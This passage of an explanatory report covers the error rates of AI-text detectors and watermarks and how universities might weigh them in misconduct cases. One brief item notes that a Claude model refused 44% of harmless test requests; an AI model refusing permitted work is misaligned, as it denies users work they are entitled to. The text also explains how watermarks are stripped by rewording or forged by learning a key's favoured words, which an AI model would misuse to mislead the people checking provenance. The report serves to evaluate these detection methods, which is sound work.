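FPR = sensitivity × [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV]

If sensitivity stays at 90%, the false-positive rate must be 3.2% in the 40% group and 11.1% in the 70% group for 95% of flags to be right in both. Honest members of the second group would then be 3.5 times as likely to be falsely flagged, purely because more of their peers use AI. The university could instead keep the false-positive rates equal, but the detector would then have to catch far less of the AI text in the second group, for example 26% compared with 90% in the first.

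A detector can't have the same sensitivity, false-positive rate and predictive value for two groups of writers unless the groups' base rates are equal or the detector produces no false positives. Smirnov cites Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) for general theorems of this kind.

Equal false-positive rates are the better goal, because they give honest people the same protection whatever their peers do. However, flags are then less reliable in one group than in the other. A panel could allow for this by using each group's own base rate, but then a student's nationality would count as evidence against her. A lower false-positive rate for everyone makes the problem much smaller. At a rate of 1%, 98.4% of flags are correct in one group in the example and 99.5% in the other.

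### What a university can do about a gap

If a detector's false-positive rate is higher for one group, the university could give that group a higher threshold. It would then miss more of the AI text from that group, and it would have to know who belongs to it, which even researchers struggle to determine. One study, which Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) defend in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, compared letters to a dermatology journal by American authors with letters by authors from three Asian countries. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, objected that many authors at American institutions grew up speaking another language. "International student" is an equally rough guide to native language, since it includes native speakers of English.

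Testing the detector on old coursework from each group would show whether its false positive rates differ, but finding enough essays is difficult. If a detector flags none of 60 essays by second-language students, its false positive rate for them could still be about 5%. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate, a university would need about 2,300 essays from each group. Few universities could find that many by autistic students, even if they had permission to look.

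Tests on old coursework also can't measure the effect of newer writing tools. In the dermatology study, detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human. After ChatGPT had polished the letters for readability, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, regardless of the authors' language background. If second-language students use such tools more than others, even with permission, detectors will flag them more often today, though an audit of their old essays would find no gap.

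Liang and colleagues advised against using detectors in education, particularly on work by non-native speakers. Dropping the detector would end its false flags but leave teachers to rely on their own suspicions, which may be biased too. Chambers and Kelley describe one admissions officer whose criteria for spotting AI essays closely resembled published descriptions of autistic storytelling. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, with Black teenagers twice as likely to say so as white or Latino ones. Yet all four detectors that Basu and colleagues tested passed Black students' essays at least as often as white students'. The teenagers' schools may have used other detectors, but the contrast suggests that some of the difference in accusations comes from which students teachers suspect.

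## Repeated tests and second opinions

A false-positive rate describes one test of one essay, but a student may hand in 40 essays over a degree. Suppose a detector flags each honest essay with probability f, independently of the others. It leaves all n of a student's essays unflagged with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate. Over 40 honest essays it comes to:

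| False-positive rate per essay | Chance of at least one false flag | Honest students affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 331 |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 39 |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 4 |

To keep an honest student's chance of being wrongly flagged below 1% over the whole degree, a university would need a detector that flags no more than about 1 honest essay in 4,000.

The formula also applies when a teacher runs one essay through several detectors and acts if any of them flags it. If four detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate and their errors are unrelated, together they would flag 3.9% of honest essays.

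### Several flags for one writer

The admissions essays offer a check on the formula, because each applicant wrote about five. On GPTZero's strictest reading, Isley and colleagues found false-positive rates of 0.1% to 0.3% per essay in the three control years. Between 0.5% and 1.4% of applicants had at least one flagged essay, and the formula predicts 0.5% to 1.5%. Those rates rest on very few flags, so the looser readings, which count every "AI" or "mixed" verdict, are a better test:

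| Detector and year | Essays flagged | Applicants flagged, by the formula | Applicants actually flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, 2020 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| GPTZero, 2021 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| GPTZero, 2022 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram, 2020 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Pangram, 2021 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| Pangram, 2022 | 2.8% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

In the last row, an office that rejected every applicant with a flagged essay would have wrongly turned away almost 12% of applicants, even though the error rate per essay seems tolerable.

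The actual figures are all a little below the formula's, so the false flags clustered only slightly by writer. If the detectors had kept flagging the same few people, the gap would have been much larger, and at the extreme the applicant rate would have equaled the essay rate.

False flags could cluster far more if a detector reacts to something lasting in a person's style. In the earlier example, a detector flags 0.5% of honest essays from 90% of students and 5.5% from the other 10%, for an overall rate of 1%. Over 40 essays, about 25% of honest students would get at least one false flag, compared with 33% in the first table. But the risk would be 18% in the larger group and 90% in the smaller one, where about two-thirds of students would get two or more.

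A panel that assumed a detector's errors were independent would badly misjudge students whose writing style tends to trigger it. If every honest essay had a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, only 6% of honest students would get two or more false flags in 40 essays, so the panel would see a second flag as strong evidence of AI use. But a second false flag is unremarkable for a student whose style triggers the detector. Running the same detector on essays the student wrote under supervision would help show whether her style explains the flags.

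Repeated flags can still be good evidence, because people who use AI tend to use it more than once. Flagged applicants averaged about 1.1 flagged essays in 2020 and about 3.6 in 2025, on GPTZero's loosest reading and assuming five essays each.

### When a second detector adds evidence

The likelihood ratio for two flags is the chance that both detectors flag an AI text, divided by the chance that both flag a human one. If the detectors' errors are independent, their individual ratios multiply, so two flags with ratios of 20 each have a combined ratio of 400. If the detectors always make the same mistakes, the second flag adds no information and the combined ratio stays at 20.

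Agreement between detectors that flag nearly everything is also worthless as evidence. Three detectors in *Style as a Confound* each flagged at least 99.8% of the human-written manuscripts.

In the 2023 experiment on TOEFL essays, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, with the same average false-positive rate, all seven would have agreed on at most about 3. A student who collected seven verdicts would therefore have had much less evidence than seven independent tests would provide.

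*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* measured the overlap on a much larger scale. It ran Open Pangram, which learned from labelled examples, and Binoculars, which measures how predictable text is, on 1.77 million human-written control pages that contained English. If the detectors' errors were independent, both would have flagged about 5,422 of the same pages. They both flagged 5,278, so on this material one detector was about as likely to flag a page falsely whether or not the other had. This is an average over the web, so the detectors could still share a weakness on some particular kind of writing.

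The detectors' misses overlapped, and those of two detectors from the same developer overlapped more. On AI texts from the RAID benchmark, the commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram had missed and 4% of those that Open Pangram had caught, or about 13% overall. If Open Pangram had already passed a text as human, treating the two detectors as independent would therefore make a clean result from Pangram 4 seem nearly three times stronger as evidence of human writing than it was. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their statistical model because of this overlap.

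### What it costs to require two flags

A cautious user might act only when both detectors flag an item. Applied to 10,000 web pages, of which AI wrote 1,000, the measured rates for Open Pangram and Binoculars give:

| Rule | AI pages flagged, of 1,000 | Human pages flagged, of 9,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram flags | 720 | 936 | 43% |
| Binoculars flags | 727 | 270 | 73% |
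| Either flags | 869 | 1,179 | 42% |
| Both flag | 578 | 27 | 96% |

Most of Open Pangram's many false flags come from bilingual pages. Requiring both Open Pangram and Binoculars to flag a page cuts false flags to a tenth of the number from Binoculars alone, but raises the share of AI pages missed from 27% to 42%.

Requiring both detectors to flag a text misses fewer AI texts when the detectors' misses overlap. Here, both detectors caught the same 58% of the AI texts, compared with the 52% expected if their misses had been independent.

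The example combines false-positive rates from web pages with sensitivities from RAID. On other material, requiring both detectors to agree can reduce sensitivity much more. In a set of 258 texts that people had written together with AI, Open Pangram flagged 94%, but only 34% were flagged by both detectors because Binoculars missed the rest. Raising a single detector's threshold also reduces false flags, so adding a second detector is worthwhile only if it loses less sensitivity for the same reduction.

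### Human readers

A teacher's judgment that an essay sounds like AI is also a test with error rates. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, measured such rates for nine paid readers. The first round used 60 nonfiction articles, half from American publications and half written by GPT-4o under the same titles. The four readers who didn't use language models for writing recognised 56.7% of the AI articles but also labelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. The five who often used language models for writing recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones, a ratio of about 23.

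The inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, close to the experienced readers' 4.4. They tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while the experienced readers knew which words the models overuse.

The five experienced readers judged 300 articles in all, including some the researchers had paraphrased or humanized. Their majority vote was wrong about only one, an AI article labelled as human. It flagged none of the 150 human articles, though by the rule of three its false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%. Individually, the five were much less reliable. One wrongly labelled 12% of the human articles, and another missed all 30 of the humanized ones. The vote did better partly because the readers looked for different things, such as invented names or unnatural quotations.

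This is strong evidence that some people can detect AI-generated text well, but it is weaker evidence about teachers, since Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five readers because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top performer. The human-written articles were also professional journalism, and newer AI models may leave fewer traces. At $2 per reader for each article, a panel of five is affordable for a disputed essay but not for every essay in a course.

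Ordinary academic readers do much worse. A systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes a test of 63 university lecturers who recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. They therefore suspected 36% of the human texts, which gives their suspicion a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 medical educators identified the source of 2.7 out of 4 texts on average, compared with 2 expected from guessing. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, 35 experts compared pairs of texts and correctly identified which was which in 48 of 69 decisions (70%). Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

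Isley and colleagues tested five admissions officers on 100 essays submitted to their own programme, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI. The officers rated each essay from 1 ("very likely human") to 6 ("very likely AI"), and their ratings had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.70, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI essay gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The experts who judged pairs of medical essays did nearly the same task, with a similar result of 70%.

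An AUC covers all thresholds, so it doesn't show how often a particular suspicion is right. When an officer leaned towards AI, rating an essay 4 or more, GPTZero had also labelled it AI 67.8% of the time. Since half the essays had that label, the likelihood ratio was about 2.1. If AI had written only 10% of the essays, such a suspicion would be right about 19% of the time. These figures assume that GPTZero's labels are correct, and they include one officer who gave nearly every essay a 2.

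### Drafts, keystrokes and interviews

Evidence about how a student worked can confirm or contradict a flag without relying on the flagged prose. Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* lists examples such as a version history in which large blocks of text appear quickly, sources that don't exist, and a student who can't explain the argument. The guidance doesn't treat any one of these as sufficient by itself, and it gives no error rates. These signs can also have innocent explanations. For example, a student who drafts in one program and pastes the result into another leaves a version history with one large block.

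Keystroke logs record every key press and its timing. People pause and revise when composing a text, but type more steadily when copying one from another screen. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) reports that software using these patterns recognised copied typing with over 95% accuracy in a controlled experiment and over 90% in a large-scale assessment. If a method with 90% accuracy errs equally often on honest and copied work, its likelihood ratio is 9, which would make it useful alongside a detector's flag.

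Paraphrasing is a harder test for keystroke detection than copying. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), volunteers answered questions unaided and then with ChatGPT, either copying its answers or rewording them as they typed. For writers the software had not seen before, F1 scores ranged from 64% to 96%. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it doesn't give the false-positive rate an accused student would want to know. The results were weaker when the researchers simulated attempts to fake natural typing. The method also needs a controlled platform that blocks pasting, so nobody can apply it afterwards to an essay written at home.

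Comparing a student's typing with her earlier typing is less promising. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* cites work by Deane and Zhang in which only a few features stayed even moderately stable from one essay prompt to the next, so a change in her typing may reflect a different assignment.

An oral interview produces new evidence, and the teacher can choose each question based on the last answer. Schnell suggests asking why the student picked an example, or how the argument would survive an unexpected assumption. He says good questions increase the total variation distance between the answers of students who did the work and those who didn't, which lowers the minimum possible error. But he gives no error rate for real interviews, and he notes that time pressure, verbal fluency and unfamiliarity with the format all affect how students perform. An interview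 also tests understanding more directly than authorship, so a teacher could clear a student who carefully studied a chatbot's essay or wrongly suspect one who wrote her own two months earlier.

An invented example shows how much an interview could still add. Suppose 80% of students who submitted AI essays fail to explain their essays in an interview, and 10% of honest students also fail. Failing has a likelihood ratio of 8, and passing has one of about 0.22. At a base rate of 1%, a flag from a detector with a likelihood ratio of 90 is right 48% of the time. If the flagged student fails the interview, the probability that she submitted an AI essay rises to 88%, and if she passes, it falls to 17%.

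### Keeping the evidence separate

That calculation is valid only if the interviewer judges the answers as she would have without the flag. A teacher who has just seen "98% AI" may hear an ordinary hesitation as a sign of guilt. Psychologists call this pull towards an initial figure anchoring. If it raises the share of honest students who fail from 10% to 30%, and the share of AI users who fail from 80% to 90%, the likelihood ratio of a failure drops from 8 to 3. The probability of AI use after a flag and a failed interview is then 73%, but a panel that still assumed a ratio of 8 would put it at 88%.

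The admissions officers' ratings suggest that suspicion affects other judgments. The more strongly an officer suspected AI, the lower she tended to rate the essay's quality, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for a separate measure of quality and for the applicant's background. Once they accounted for suspicion, GPTZero's label made no measurable difference to the rating. The officers saw no detector scores, so this wasn't a test of anchoring. Some may also have become suspicious because they thought an essay was weak. Even so, an honest applicant whose essay sounded like AI could have received a lower rating for it.

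A university can reduce the problem by having someone who hasn't seen the score conduct the interview. It could also mix in some students who wrote their essays under supervision. Their results would show how often honest students fail the interview, which is the missing false-positive rate.

Teachers can also mistakenly count their original suspicion again after the test. Suppose 10% of essays in a course are AI-generated, and a teacher thinks one of them sounds like a chatbot. If her suspicion has the same likelihood ratio as the admissions officers' judgments, 2.1, it raises the probability to 19%. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 90, if it were independent of her suspicion, would raise the probability to 95%. If she then tells a panel that the style was suspicious too, and the panel multiplies the odds by 2.1 again, the probability rises to 98% with no new evidence.

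Even the 95% is probably too high, because she chose the essay for the same qualities that the detector may react to. A detector that flags 1% of all honest essays might flag 5% of the honest ones that sound like a chatbot. The flag's likelihood ratio would then be 18, and the probability would fall to 81%. Schnell's advice to set the prior before examining the essay avoids the double counting but doesn't correct the false-positive rate. To correct that rate, a university would have to measure how often the detector flags old essays that its own teachers find suspicious.

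## Watermark checks and their designed error rates

A university that uses a classifier has to measure the false-positive rate on old human writing and hope the rate still holds. A watermark check can avoid much of this work because the company behind the AI model adds a hidden statistical pattern to the output and can calculate beforehand how often human writing would match that pattern by chance.

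### Planting and finding a green-list mark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher chance of being the next token. The watermark adds three steps:

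1. A program combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a string of random numbers.
2. Those numbers split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token, and the model then picks the next token as usual.

The lists change with the preceding tokens, so no token is always green. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If green and red tokens are equally likely before the bonus, the chance of a green one rises from 50% to 88%. But the bonus has little effect when a single red token is already almost certain. If that token had a 99.9% chance before the bonus, its chance falls only to 99.3%.

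To check a text, someone with the key rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require the language model. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens checked, γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list, and g is the number of green tokens in the text. A writer who doesn't know the key picks green tokens at the rate γ, so γT is the expected count in unmarked text. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, which measures how much it typically varies by chance. The z-score is the number of green tokens above the expected count, in standard deviations.

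Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each token, and the check finds 134 green tokens. The expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so z = 34/7.07, or about 4.8. For unmarked text, this is like getting at least 134 heads in 200 coin tosses, which has a chance of under one in a million. The same share of green tokens is weaker evidence in a shorter text. With 67 green tokens out of 100, z is only 3.4, and chance would produce a count at least that high in about one in 2,300 unmarked texts.

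### How SynthID-Text differs

The green-list bonus distorts the model's word probabilities. SynthID-Text, a scheme from Google DeepMind, can avoid this. The model first draws several candidate tokens using its ordinary probabilities (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). The key and the preceding tokens then determine a random-looking score for each candidate. (Google calls these scores g-values, but they are unrelated to the count g above.) The candidates play a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins, and the winner becomes the next token.

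Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives each word a 50% chance, the scores are 0 or 1, and the tournament has one round between two draws. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws are "grey", so its chance rises to 75%. After other preceding words, the scores may be reversed, which lowers its chance to 25%. Its chance still averages 50% over many contexts. But the winning word scores 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for words picked without the key, and the detector checks for that surplus.

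Real tournaments have many rounds. The simplest detector averages the chosen token's scores over all of them, according to *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025). Google also designed a more complex detector, a small machine-learning model trained on samples of marked and unmarked text. This detector loses much of the statistical advantage of a watermark.

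### Choosing a false-positive rate in advance

The coin-toss calculation doesn't depend on how people write. A novelist and a second-language student are equally ignorant of the key, so neither can favour green tokens. A designer can therefore pick a false-positive rate first and work out the threshold from it. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5:

| Highest false-positive rate allowed | Green tokens needed, of 200 | Most false flags to expect in a billion human texts |
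|---|---|---|
| 1% | 117 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 123 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 134 | 1,000 |

Even a one-in-a-million false positive rate produces about 1,000 false flags in a billion human-written items. These would be a small share of all flags unless AI text were very rare. If AI wrote 1 in 10,000 of a billion texts and the check found 90% of them, it would produce 90,000 correct flags, and about 99% of all flags would be right. Still, each false flag could lead to an accusation that looks nearly impossible to rebut. Nemecek and colleagues note that OpenAI raised the problem of scale in 2024, when it explained why it had not released a text watermark it had built.

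### Where the calculation fails

The formula treats each token as a separate coin toss. Repetition breaks this assumption, because the same preceding tokens always produce the same green list. If a 50-token chorus appears four times in a song and 34 of its 50 tokens are green, the check counts 136 green tokens out of 200, which gives a z-score of 5.1. But there were only 50 separate tosses, and 34 or more heads in 50 tosses happens about once in 130 tries. A well-designed check counts each combination of token and preceding tokens only once.

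Common phrases cause a similar problem across different writers. If a company's key makes "the" green after "of", everyone who writes "of the" gets a green token. The designed rate is correct on average over all the keys the company could have drawn, but the company draws one key and uses it on everything. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheme in which 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average rate is 1%, but a company that drew one of the bad keys would flag 10% of human text.

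They then tested nine watermarking schemes for text and images, using 1,000 keys and an advertised error rate of 1%. OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, which they rebuilt from the company's technical report, averaged close to 1%, but some keys produced rates well above that. On material such as Python code and screenshots of web pages, the worst rates they found for any scheme exceeded 40%. These results show that the formula can't rule out a bad key, but not that any company has one, because the keys companies use are secret.

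A stricter threshold lowers the risk of drawing a key with a high false-positive rate. If a designer sets the average false-positive rate over all keys at 1 in 40,000, which is 0.5% of 0.5%, then at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%. Otherwise the average would be higher. The risk of drawing one of those keys and the risk of a false flag from any other key then add up to at most 1%. In the 200-token example, the threshold rises from 117 green tokens to 129, so the check misses more AI text. Dao and colleagues found that this loss was small for most of the schemes.

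This remedy doesn't work for SynthID's trained detector, because no formula gives the distribution of its scores on unmarked text. Its users have to set the threshold on a sample of such text, much as they would for a classifier. Dao and colleagues calculate the chance of a false match as

(1 + number of unmarked samples that look at least as marked) / (1 + number of samples)

With n samples, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a claim of one in a million would need about a million unmarked texts similar to the one being tested. On Python code, every key that Dao and colleagues tried with this detector produced a higher false-positive rate than advertised. They believe that Google and Anthropic use this kind of detector, although neither company has published the details. *TextSeal* (2026) used a z-score instead of the trained detector because the latter has no guaranteed false-positive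 rate.

Very short texts can't provide strong evidence. Even if every token is green, a passage needs at least 20 tokens to get the chance of a false match below one in a million. Predictable text has a similar limitation, however long it is. In Anthropic's example, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark has no choice to influence.

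Checking one item against many keys raises the false-positive rate, just as running an essay through many detectors does. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) examines schemes that use different keys to identify different users. If each key has a one-in-a-million false-positive rate, checking human texts against 1,000 keys gives a false match for about one text in 1,000.

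The formula also doesn't cover marks that someone has copied or forged. Light editing leaves most of a watermark in place, so someone could make a harmless chatbot answer offensive by changing a few words, and it would still match. Human work is also easy to mark. Anthropic confirms that translations by Claude carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word, so translating someone's report into French and back would mark it. A more determined forger could collect thousands of marked responses, work out which words the key makes more likely after common phrases, and write with those words. The European Commission (2026) includes the difficulty of learning and forging a mark in its criteria for judging text watermarks. A one-in-a-million error rate covers only coincidental matches, so a panel that suspects forgery needs other evidence, such as drafts.

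### What a check misses

Companies usually report sensitivity at a false-positive rate much higher than one in a million. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for textGrain at a target false-positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse on mathematics texts. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

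At 200 tokens, the likelihood ratio of a match is therefore about 80, no better than that of a good classifier. After the edits, it is about 17.

Nemecek and colleagues got weaker results for SynthID-Text. They used the public version to watermark two open models' answers to 500 prompts, and set the detection threshold at a 1% false-positive rate on unmarked answers. The simple averaging detector caught 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On computer code it was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other. At least a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have separated them. Anthropic and Google may use stronger settings or better detectors, but outsiders can't check.

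Part of the weakness comes from leaving the writing unchanged. In a test in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a green-list mark with a bonus of 2 reached an average z-score above 5 in 35 tokens, helped by a search method that seeks out green words. By contrast, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), OpenAI's textGrain keeps some extra randomness in the choice of words, which makes answers less repetitive but the mark harder to find. OpenAI says that textGrain did at least as well as the alternatives, including SynthID for text, in its own comparisons, but it published no figures for them.

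A check also misses all AI text that never had a mark. Suppose that 30% of AI text comes from generators that plant a mark, and the check finds 90% of that text. Its sensitivity to AI text in general is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. If there was a 30% chance that AI wrote an essay, a clean result lowers it only to about 24%. Here is the same calculation for wider coverage, ignoring the tiny false-positive rate:

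| Share of AI text with a mark | Sensitivity | Chance that an unflagged essay is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 60% | 54% | 16% |
| 90% | 81% | 8% |
| 100% | 90% | 4% |

A match is much stronger evidence. With 27% sensitivity and a one-in-a-million false-positive rate, its likelihood ratio is 270,000, which raises the 30% chance to near certainty. With a 1% false-positive rate, the ratio falls to 27 and the probability after a match is 92%.

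The relevant coverage also differs from a company's market share, because a student who means to break the rules can choose a generator that plants no mark, such as an open model on her own computer, or reword the output. Even models that plant a mark may not mark all their text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the mark if someone changes certain settings that control how the model picks words.

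### From a match to a broken rule

A genuine match means that a model that watermarks its output produced many of the words in the text. Like a classifier's flag, it doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. Anthropic states that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

The strength of a watermark match depends on how many of the words the model chose, not on how much of the thinking it did. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it will hand in fully marked text, although every argument is hers. If a student asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the corrections will probably be too few to produce a match. Larger edits are riskier. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy press releases they wrote themselves could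 leave an AI signature in the text.

The designed error rate doesn't apply neatly to human drafts with AI edits. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes text with no watermark, while these drafts are partly watermarked. They found little published evidence on how often checks flag such drafts.

### Images, audio and signed metadata

Watermarks for images and audio hide a signal in the pixels or the sound. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, says Google designed SynthID to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. Some image schemes hide a string of bits, which a second program tries to read back. An unmarked image should match each bit half the time, so the coin-toss calculation applies again. With a 48-bit string, for example, about one unmarked image in 3 million would match at least 41 bits by chance.

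In practice, the reading program may return similar bits for similar images, and false positives become more likely if a company's string happens to resemble those bits. Dao and colleagues tested image watermarks on chest X-rays and screenshots and found false-positive rates well above the designed 1% for some keys. They didn't test SynthID, Google's image watermark, so their results justify caution about unusual images but don't measure SynthID's error rate.

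Unlike watermark checks, signed provenance metadata, for which the main standard is C2PA, has no designed statistical error rate, because nobody can produce a valid signature by coincidence. A valid record can still mislead people about how a file was made. Anthropic's signature, for instance, indicates only that Claude processed a file, which could be a human photograph that Claude converted to another format. Misses are common because taking a screenshot, re-saving a file or converting it can strip the record. A missing record is therefore very weak evidence that a person made the image.

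### Which companies mark their output

Anthropic now lists 18 Claude models whose text carries a version of the SynthID-Text watermark worldwide. It also attaches C2PA records to supported files. Anyone can check those records, but the text detector is in private preview. Eligible users include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations, so a university could apply but an accused student probably couldn't.

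Google has put SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. In October 2026 it opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site checks images, video and audio. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Google bars bulk queries, which limits the site's use for measuring error rates (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

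OpenAI began adding textGrain to ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU in October 2026. Business customers anywhere can turn it on for some models, but it is off by default outside the EU. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the text detector. OpenAI says it restricts access because of the risk of misses and false positives. It also marks images and, since July 2026, audio with SynthID, and offers a public tool to check both.

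Without the key, an outsider can barely tell whether a model watermarks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, repeatedly asked Claude models to write a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark that depends on the preceding tokens should make the choice of fruit vary with the digits. Ten early versions of the test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says it has one. A redesigned test found that Fable's choices shifted with the digits, and found no shift in two Claude models that were then unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set beforehand. After Anthropic started marking the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size with no refusals. That makes a watermark the likelier explanation, although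 an unmarked open model had also produced a shift that large.

Nemecek and colleagues point out that someone who contests a watermark match has to rely on the tools of the company that produced the match, and that no company has published how it calibrated its text detector. They recommend independent audits, and detectors that return a score as well as a verdict.

### Marking duties in the EU, China and California

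In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form that allows detection. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Older systems had until 2 December, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Providers who fail to comply now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

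About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the duty to make AI text detectable, and the code commits them to providing detection systems. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the code's drafters treated text under 200 tokens as very short. Many discussion posts and short exam answers fall below that length. The duty also doesn't give everyone a detector. Ball (2026) complains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people who come across marked content can't access the tools that would identify it.

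China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on AI content in many situations and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. The hidden label is lost when someone copies text out of a file.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the act's start date to 2 August 2026. The act doesn't require providers to mark text, so it gives California teachers no new way to check essays.

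## Choosing a threshold by the cost of each error

The designer of a watermark check has to choose a false-positive rate, and the user of a classifier has to choose a threshold or accept the maker's. The right choice depends on what happens to the writer after a text is flagged. Wrongly labelling a blog post as AI-generated does less harm than wrongly expelling a student, so an expulsion needs stronger evidence.

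### When a flag justifies action

Let q be the chance that a flag is right. Acting on the flag prevents a miss with probability q and harms an honest writer with probability 1 − q. If C_miss is the harm of a miss and C_FP is the harm of acting on a false flag, acting does more good than harm on average when

q × C_miss > (1 − q) × C_FP

Solving for q gives the decision rule:

act only if q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_miss)

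If a false accusation and a miss are equally bad, a flag justifies action when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a false accusation is 9 times as bad as a miss, the flag must be at least 90% likely to be right, and if it is 99 times as bad, at least 99%.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. Doctors often act on much lower probabilities, because missing a disease can be far worse than an unnecessary procedure. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor acts at a 10% risk, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. A misconduct panel would normally treat a false accusation as worse than a missed case.

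The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the legal use of this approach to papers by Kaplan (1968) and Cullison (1969). *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026) quotes older maxims from Voltaire, who preferred acquitting two guilty people to convicting one innocent person, and Benjamin Franklin, who put the number at a hundred. If these numbers are read as how many times worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal, they require a probability of guilt of 67% and 99% respectively. By the same reading, a university that decides cases on the balance of probabilities treats finding an innocent student guilty as no worse than clearing a guilty one, which few universities would defend if the penalty were expulsion.

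The rule also gives a minimum likelihood ratio. The odds that a flag is right must exceed C_FP/C_miss, and those odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. With b as the base rate, this means

minimum likelihood ratio = (C_FP / C_miss) × (1 − b) / b

| Harm of a false flag relative to a miss | Required probability | Minimum ratio, base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
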